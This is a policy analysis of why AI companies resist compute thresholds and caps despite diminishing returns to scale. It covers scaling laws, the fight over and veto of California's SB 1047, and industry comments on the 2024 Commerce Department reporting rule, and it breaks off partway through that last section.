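# Why AI companies resist limits on computing power even when extra computing power yields less

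## What compute limits are and why falling returns should make them cheap

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A compute limit is a rule that requires developers who use large amounts of compute to report or take safety measures, or that bans them from exceeding a set amount. The US government issued an executive order with reporting requirements in 2023, the European Union included safety requirements in its AI Act in 2024, and US states have since passed their own laws. AI companies fought many such rules, including some whose thresholds few or no existing models had crossed.

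AI companies' resistance to compute limits is puzzling because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before, as AI researchers have known since at least 2020. If the last unit adds little, a company should not mind much when a rule takes it away. Whether that follows depends on the kind of rule and on how quickly the gains shrink.

### How developers count compute

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run might use a total of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The speed of the chips is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A rule can therefore limit the total computation used to train a model, in FLOP, or the speed of the hardware, in FLOP/s.

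The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to finish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for one training run at a leading company at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

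### Four kinds of limit

The lightest kind of limit is a duty to report. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a developer had to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The order also covered cloud companies with very large clusters of chips, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

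The next kind of limit is a compute threshold that triggers safety duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company may legally train a model with a hundred times that much compute if it carries out these duties.

A cap on training runs forbids developers to use more than a set amount of computing power in any one run. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal, would have had governments prohibit any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require developers to show evidence of safety above a lower threshold. A cap on hardware restricts the chips or data centers a company may have, or how fast it may run them.

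Most of the detailed plans combine several kinds of limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, and allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) sets the ban at 10^27 FLOP and counts the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, sets the same limit on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes building the cap into the chips, which would stop working when they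 reached it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put four of these plans side by side; the table adds the 2023 one.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Duties begin at | Limit on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | an unspecified lower figure | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval, monitoring) | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
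| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | FLOP caps built into chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (reporting, license) | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the 10^25 figure only as an example of an initial ceiling. Even so, the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which matters a great deal to a company. The treaty's limit is below the compute used to train some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre's was above that used for any model trained at the time of writing.

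No national government has enacted a cap on training runs. In September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the European, American and British arrangements, none of which forbids a training run of any size. The closest thing to an enacted hardware cap is the set of US export controls on advanced chips, which restrict buyers in China but not American companies. Two bills in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would restrict American companies too. The proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act would immediately halt new AI data centers above 20 megawatts, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 4214*. The other bill, which Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating.

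### How fast the returns fall

The evidence for falling returns is a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained language models of very different sizes and measured the loss of each: how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so that lower is better. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, and over a more than millionfold range the results showed no sign of leaving it. Researchers now usually write the curve as

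L = E + A·C^(−a)

In the formula L = E + A·C^(−a), L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor that more compute cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05. They fitted their curve without a floor, though they noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

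With a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The marginal return, meaning how much the last FLOP reduces the loss, is the size of the curve's slope, a·A·C^(−a−1). Ten times the compute multiplies this by 10^(−1.05), or about 0.089, so the last FLOP of the larger run reduces the loss about one-eleventh as much as the last FLOP of the smaller one.

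Estimates of the exponent differ. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155, from later experiments. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 30%, but the yield of the last FLOP falls to about one-fourteenth of its earlier value, a slightly steeper drop than at an exponent of 0.05. With the paper's constants, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers total loss from about 1.84 to 1.80. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute at 0.155 and about a million times at 0.05.

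Neither curve has a plateau. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, and would keep doing so as long as the law held, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes both that returns diminish and that scale "remains productive". The law also describes a fixed training recipe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings, and better data or algorithms can shift the whole curve. Progress can therefore speed up, as OpenAI's pretraining gains did in 2026, even while marginal returns fall along the curve.

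Falling returns do not necessarily mean that progress will hit a wall and stop. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) infers a wall from scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where its fitted curve gives only one or two percentage points for each further tenfold increase in compute. But a score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears 100, even if the model keeps improving.

### What a small improvement is worth

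A small fall in a model's loss can be worth a lot of money, because customers pay for what the model can do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why small gains matter. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one error ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time is then ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test therefore makes the model useful for tasks about ten times as long.

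They also tested the idea by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers and asking them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The formula is still an idealization. In the experiment, the models' own mistakes made later mistakes more likely, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this, and the best of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps. Adding up numbers from a list is also very different from paid work.

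Gundlach and colleagues make a serious argument that makes the companies' resistance harder to understand. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with a follower on a constant budget, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage in loss, a measure of prediction error, grows for some years, peaks, and then shrinks toward zero. If this is right, even the leading company would eventually give up little by no longer increasing its spending.

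Three of the same researchers have since narrowed the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper bound, such as an exam score. On an unbounded measure, the gap can last forever if the measure grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow growth. Their example is two software engineers. One checks the code at fixed intervals and wants fewer errors in each interval, so this engineer soon sees little difference between the models. The other cares about the longest task a model can finish unaided, and keeps seeing a difference. If AI companies earn their money mainly from customers like the second engineer, falling returns on loss are weak evidence of what a cap would cost them.

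### What a limit should cost a company

If a company increases its training compute until one more dollar of it would earn back exactly one dollar, a limit above that amount costs the company nothing today apart from any paperwork. Such a limit is called non-binding. It is therefore puzzling that companies spent money and political capital opposing limits of this sort.

Even a cap slightly below the chosen amount should be cheap, since the compute it removes was barely worth its price. The power law allows a rough calculation. Assume that a = 0.05, that revenue rises in proportion to the fall in loss, and that rivals do not react. A cap at 1/k of the chosen compute then costs, as a share of the planned training budget,

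(k^a − 1)/a − (1 − 1/k)

For a $500 million run, a cap 10% below the planned compute costs the company less than $3 million. A cap at half the plan costs about $100 million, and a cap at a tenth of the plan costs about $770 million, which is more than the run itself. Falling returns therefore make only shallow limits cheap. A company that sells AI for long tasks or depends on being ahead would lose more than these amounts, though a cap that also limited its rivals might cost it less.

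The plan does not stand still, either. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that pace reflects what companies want, a cap that exactly matched this year's run would stand at a fifth of next year's and at one twenty-fifth of the run after that. So the sensible quantity to look at is an expected cost over several years:

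expected cost = K + p·D + q·T

K is the cost of compliance, meaning reports, audits, staff and delay. The chance that the limit, as written, binds later is p, and the loss if it does is D. The chance that somebody tightens the limit is q, and the further loss if they do is T. The expected future losses can easily exceed K. A one-in-twenty chance of the $770 million loss above is an expected loss of about $39 million before discounting.

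None of these quantities is public, but there is some evidence on the two chances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, so a threshold that applies to few companies when it becomes law may soon apply to many. But for a threshold, D is only the cost of meeting the duties, because the company can still train the model.

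It is reasonable to worry that limits will tighten, since advisers commonly recommend adjustable thresholds. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that lawmakers should be able to update the figures and even replace the metric. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill from Sanders and Casar would let the head of a new department define "advanced" AI with a threshold that changes with the technology. Adjustments can also loosen limits, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

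Better algorithms can make a compute cap hurt a company less or more. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. A company under a fixed cap could therefore keep improving its models, which lowers D, but regulators who worry about ability would have a reason to lower the cap, which raises q. A developer may also get around a cap by using more compute for inference, the running of a trained model. If it lets a model reason longer or try repeatedly, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may match one trained with 10^26. Ansari notes that none of the existing thresholds counts inference compute.

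### Explanations and how to tell them apart

Four explanations for the resistance start from compute itself. The first is sunk investment, since companies have already paid for or signed contracts for chips and data centers that will pay off only if heavily used. The second is investor expectations. A company whose valuation rests on promised growth could suffer as soon as a limit passes, years before the limit restricts its computing. The third is option value, the worth of keeping a future choice open. A new method might make it worthwhile to do a run a hundred times larger, which a cap would rule out. The fourth is competitive signaling. A company may fight limits to show customers, recruits and rivals that it intends to stay ahead, though a protest letter is a poor signal because any weaker company could send one too.

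The rival explanations have little to do with returns to compute. A law with a compute threshold may also expose a developer to lawsuits or penalties over harm that its model causes. It may give regulators so much discretion that companies cannot predict what compliance will require. State laws may conflict, leaving a company with different rules for the same product. Developers who release open weights, files that anyone can download and modify, cannot control the copies and may be unable to meet duties that depend on such control. And some executives and investors may sincerely believe that limits slow a useful technology or let China take the lead.

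Public statements alone can't show why a company opposes a limit, since it has reason to give its most respectable motive. Aguirre observes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI companies usually say they support reasonable regulation but oppose nearly every specific proposal, including California's SB 1047. Their reactions when one feature of a rule changes are more useful evidence. If objections fade when lawmakers drop the liability but keep the compute threshold, compute was not the main problem. If companies fight a rule that only requires them to report, K is too small to explain their opposition, and fear of later tightening is a better explanation. If a company accepts a rule from Congress that it fought in a state legislature, it is probably worried about conflicting laws.

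Differences between companies also help show why they resist limits. Sunk investment should matter most to companies that own data centers or have long contracts for them, and open-weight duties to those that publish their models. During a slowdown, a company that looked only at today's marginal return would object less, whereas one that wanted to keep the option of pursuing a breakthrough would go on objecting. Filings to investors deserve more trust than letters to legislators, because misleading investors carries legal penalties. A lab that proposes a limit of its own probably doesn't believe that all limits are wrong.

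Almost all of this evidence concerns opposition to thresholds, which is different from opposition to caps. Under a 10^26 threshold, a company can still train whatever it likes if it takes on the required duties, so companies that fought thresholds may have been objecting to the duties. A cap would limit the compute itself. A company that planned to exceed the cap might resist it far harder than anyone resisted a threshold, while a company that planned to stay below it might welcome it if it held back rivals.

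## California's SB 1047 and the companies that fought it

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. OpenAI, Meta, Google, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors and many trade associations opposed it, although no publicly released model was then known to be large enough for the bill to cover.

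### What the bill required

The duties applied to "covered models", which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the final text, defines in two ways. A model was covered if training it both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model was also covered if a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, and the fine-tuning both took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

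The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable disasters. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive passages removed.

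Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and put safeguards in place. The bill's only outright prohibition was on releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After release, the developer had to undergo a yearly outside audit, provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported problems to the state.

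The bill also covered cloud providers that ran a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. When a customer bought enough compute to train a covered model, the bill required the provider to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the compute for. The provider also had to be able to cut off the customer's access.

The bill let the Attorney General enforce these requirements and ask a court to stop any violation. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $500 million, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and $150 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

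From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute figures every year, with the approval of a nine-member board with one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. The agency could not have changed the two dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

### How many models would have crossed the threshold

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist". In July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so both statements describe what outsiders knew.

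Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener in August that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But the firm had used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and no known model was covered.

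The firm's letter also makes a better argument, citing an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer that had just trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. The leading companies could therefore expect the duties to apply to them almost as soon as the law took effect. They were planning to cross the threshold, which partly explains why they fought it before anyone had crossed it.

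### Whether the threshold would have reached small companies

Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting" and predicted that it would soon apply to a large number of startups. The firm argued that chips keep improving, so an amount of compute that looks enormous now will be ordinary in a decade. It cited the US export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", whose wording would restrict today's smartphones. The firm also objected that, from 2027, officials could redefine a covered model with unlimited discretion. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, made a similar complaint in a joint letter with seven other groups, and added that the average market price of cloud compute is hard to determine.

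The $100 million floor defeats most of this argument. Because a model had to pass both tests, the amount of compute that actually brought a newly trained model under the law was the larger of two numbers:

effective threshold = max(T, $100 million / p)

SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set number of operations, initially 10^26. MIRI estimates that 10^24 operations cost about $1 million, so $100 million would buy about 10^26, and the two thresholds started out roughly equal. If the price of compute had then halved, $100 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could have used that many before the law imposed any duties. The old export controls counted only speed, not price, so a phone can exceed them.

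The cost floor also limited what officials could do. If the agency had cut the compute figure to 10^25 in 2027, a run of that size would still have been exempt, because it costs about $10 million at MIRI's price. Lowering the figure would have had an effect only if the price of compute had risen above MIRI's. Raising it would have exempted more models. The Assembly committee pointed out that only the legislature could change the floor itself.

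Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case on fine-tuning. On August 2, when it wrote, the rule for fine-tuned models had no dollar minimum, so officials could have lowered the compute threshold until it applied to startups that adapt other companies' models. Lawmakers closed this gap later in August by adding the $10 million floor. The bill's earliest version had a larger gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's spring 2024 analysis, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. As algorithms improved, that wording would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Wiener said he had added the $100 million test to keep startups outside the bill's scope.

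Over time the law would still have covered more companies, because developers were spending more. At the firm's own growth figure of 4.1-fold a year, and if the price of compute halves every two years, the cost of a developer's largest run grows about 2.9-fold a year. A company that spends $12 million on a run today would then pass $100 million in two years. A company spending that much is not a small business, even if it calls itself a startup. Andreessen Horowitz replied that early-stage startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that some had raised more than that from investors, not that they had spent it on compute for one model.

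### Liability

Most of the letters objected to liability. In a coalition letter in May, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) complained that developers could be liable for later uses of their models outside their control. According to Fortune (2024), Meta and Google said that rules should focus on people who exploit AI systems to do harm rather than on developers. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto and warned of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability".

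Wiener answered that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer for compensation under ordinary tort law. That risk applies to models of every size. He wrote that his bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. He understated the bill's reach, since it also allowed a penalty for an imminent threat. The Chamber's phrase was also wrong about the final text, which required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard based on fault.

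The industry was largely right that the bill created new liability. Andreessen Horowitz noted that contracts usually limit what a software company owes its customers. The final bill would have weakened that protection by voiding any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to a customer. It also would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to escape liability.

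Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored the bill, thought liability explained the backlash. "Liability is alien to tech," Gandhi said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). This is an opponent's guess at the companies' motives, but it fits the letters better than any theory about the value of compute.

Y Combinator, an investor that funds and trains startups, warned in a letter with more than 130 founders that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill at that stage required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction made in good faith would not count. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks, and that their lawyers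 would tell them to list every imaginable danger. Lawmakers later dropped the perjury clause.

### Vague duties and missing standards

Meta's main complaint was that nobody knew how to do what the bill required. In a June letter to Wiener, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that the industry had no benchmarks for the bill's safety tests. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which publish open software or models, thought the required "reasonable assurance" of safety was too open-ended.

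SB 1047 required developers to provide reasonable assurance, which its text explicitly distinguished from certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* cites this against critics who claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Y Combinator feared that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm, but the bill could apply only if training the algorithm took 10^26 operations and $100 million. Meta's objection that the necessary tests did not exist yet was harder to answer, because developers would have had to consider guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing.

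Lawmakers responded to several of these objections, as a comparison of the bill in early summer with the final text shows.

| Provision | Early summer 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models covered | at least 3 × 10^25 operations | the same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Standard for developers | reasonable assurance | reasonable care |
| Yearly statement to the state | under penalty of perjury | signature of a senior officer |
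| Shutdown ability | every covered model | models the developer controls |
| Civil penalties | any violation | violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | from 2028 | every year from 2026 |
| Who resets the compute figures | a new Frontier Model Division | an existing agency, with a board's approval |

The August amendments made only the audit date stricter for developers, but most opponents still opposed the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published a coalition letter that opposed the amended bill and described its effects as reaching "far beyond 'Big Tech'". NetChoice and its co-signers credited lawmakers with good faith, but said that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

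### Open-weight models

Companies that publish their models' weights had a particular reason to worry about the bill, since they cannot control the copies. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models openly for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them.

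Andreessen Horowitz objected, correctly at the time, that developers would have to be able to shut down even models they no longer controlled. Wiener had written in July that the duty applied only to models in a developer's control, but the definition in the June text lacked that condition for covered models, and the final text added it.

A harder problem was that a developer's safety protocol had to assess what could happen if other people modified the model after release. A company that sells access through its own servers can manage this because it controls the modifications, but a company that publishes the weights must consider everything a capable stranger might do, and might conclude that it cannot release the model at all. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that startups cared about this because many of them cannot afford to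 train their own models and use open-weight ones instead. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

Andreessen Horowitz went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. This was wrong. The duties fell on "developers", and a company became one only by training a covered model from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold. The original developer remained responsible for many modified copies, which the bill called derivatives. Read literally, though, the final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The cheap modifications that worried Meta most would have fallen outside that definition, probably by accident.

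Fear that SB 1047 would harm open-weight models is a real reason to oppose it, and has little to do with wanting more compute. Meta could still have trained as large a model as it liked, but the bill would have made it riskier to release the model's weights.

### State or federal law

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on August 21, after the main amendments. Kwon argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security and the federal government has the experts. He wrote that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. He did not object to the bill's threshold, audits or liability.

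Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but pointed out that it had not acted, and said that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law. He added that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to any company that did business there.

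Trade associations sided with OpenAI. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) wanted to leave frontier safety to the federal AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned of conflicting rules. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. The firm also claimed that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it reached too far beyond the state's borders.

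OpenAI's argument has some credibility because, in the same letter, Kwon praised President Biden's executive order, which used the same figure of 10^26 operations. So OpenAI did not object to a compute threshold in itself, at least in a federal rule. But SB 1047 went well beyond the order's reporting duties by adding audits, lawsuits and a ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. If OpenAI disliked those duties, it could have found it convenient to argue about which government should impose them.

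### The companies and employees who supported it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in July that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Among other changes, it wanted them to drop the planned Frontier Model Division, and they did. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and still disliked some parts. Five days later Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

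Anthropic and xAI were also training models at the frontier and had the same reasons as OpenAI to expect to cross 10^26. xAI, Musk's company, was building one of the world's largest training clusters in Memphis. If plans for large training runs were enough to make a company fight the bill, both should have fought it. Each had other reasons for its position. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded developer, and Musk had warned about AI for years.

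Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that staff at all three companies publicly backed the bill their employers opposed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team, told The Markup that he valued the bill's whistleblower protections and did not trust companies to follow their own procedures when a lot of money was at stake. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, endorsed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had led AI research at Google's cloud division, opposed it.

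### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) gave the threshold as his main reason for vetoing the bill. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored how people use a system, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making critical decisions with sensitive data.

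Andreessen Horowitz feared that the threshold would cover too many developers, whereas Newsom thought it would miss too many dangerous models. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing. He did not mention liability or open-weight models.

The industry therefore got the veto it wanted, but mostly for reasons it had not given in its letters. If Newsom had taken his own reasons literally, he would have asked for a broader law. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he recruited experts the same day to help the state write better rules. Li was one of the group's leaders, and its work resulted in the report on frontier AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues.

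### How far the companies were resisting a compute limit

SB 1047 did not cap computing power, so it would not have stopped companies from adding more, even where the extra yielded less. Wiener stressed that developers needed no license and that the bill did not "ban models above a certain size".

The developers who expected to exceed the threshold complained about it least. OpenAI wrote about federal law, and the passages journalists quoted from Meta and Google were about standards, open source, misuse and California's business climate. Complaints about the 10^26 threshold and how it might change came mainly from investors and trade groups, who spoke for many companies far below it. They had an interest in open-weight models and in the growth of the startups they fund, but the bill would not have covered the training runs of most of those startups.

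The cost of compliance is also unlikely to explain why the largest companies opposed the bill. They had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out, and the bill would have given that promise legal force. Even the maximum fine looks modest as an expected cost, since a 1% chance of a $50 million penalty works out to $500,000, on a model that cost $500 million to train. The larger risks were uncapped damages and a court order that kept a finished model off the market. A company would fear those risks more as its models became more valuable, regardless of how much the last unit of computing power improved them.

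Some of the opposition to SB 1047 would also apply to a cap on computing power. NetChoice's coalition objected in principle to regulating the development of models, and Andreessen Horowitz wrote that American technology had succeeded because companies could research and build largely without rules until they had a product to sell. Anyone who holds these views would oppose a cap on training even more strongly. The bill would also have required cloud providers to identify their largest customers, which would have interfered directly with the sale of compute. The California Chamber of Commerce called this requirement "industry-killing", although a provider's first violation would have carried a fine of no more than $50,000.

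The August amendments are only a partial test of the companies' motives. Lawmakers softened the bill's liability provisions but kept its compute threshold. Anthropic then gave the bill qualified support, and OpenAI opposed it. But a good deal of liability remained, so opponents who cared only about liability still had reason to object. A year later, California came closer to separating the threshold from liability with SB 53, a lighter law that also had a compute threshold. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

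## Rules that only ask companies to report their compute

On September 9, 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the US Commerce Department proposed a much lighter rule. Developers would have had to tell the department about their largest training runs and computing clusters and answer its questions, but they would not have needed an audit or anyone's permission. The industry's trade associations, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, asked the department to change the paperwork but did not ask it to drop the rule.

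### What the Commerce Department proposed

The proposal carried out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required the department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and now it wanted regular reports.

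Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about a month at 40% of that speed.

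Companies would have to report four times a year on their plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about the training itself, the company's physical and computer security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find dangerous behavior in a model. The company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

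BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It wrote that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which comes to about 333 hours per company if 15 reported.

BIS could not have refused or delayed a training run under the rule, so a company could have announced a run on April 15 and started it the next day. But if a company had failed to report, the government could have forced it to hand over the information or prosecuted it, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

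The Commerce Department justified the rule by military needs. It wanted to know whether American companies could supply models for defense products, how reliable and secure those models were, and whether the government should encourage companies to develop more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the reports as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of other defense industries and did not mention limiting compute.

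### What the trade associations asked for

CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, three of the associations that had opposed SB 1047, sent comments. So did the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven technology, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. The table shows what each said about the main features of the proposal. FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records.

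| Commenter | How often to report | Secrecy | The 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | once or twice a year | FOIA exemption, secure submission | no change requested |
| SIIA | once or twice a year | clarity on FOIA, secure submission | no change requested |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | once a year | FOIA exemption, secure storage | not mentioned |
| Center for Data Innovation | not mentioned | not mentioned | replace with a test of performance |

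CCIA wrote that it appreciated and wanted to support BIS's efforts. It asked BIS to give companies 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions, and to let them confirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still running rather than describe it again. It also wanted BIS to consult the industry when writing the questions. Its only request about the threshold was that everyone count compute the same way, and it recommended the method of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers.

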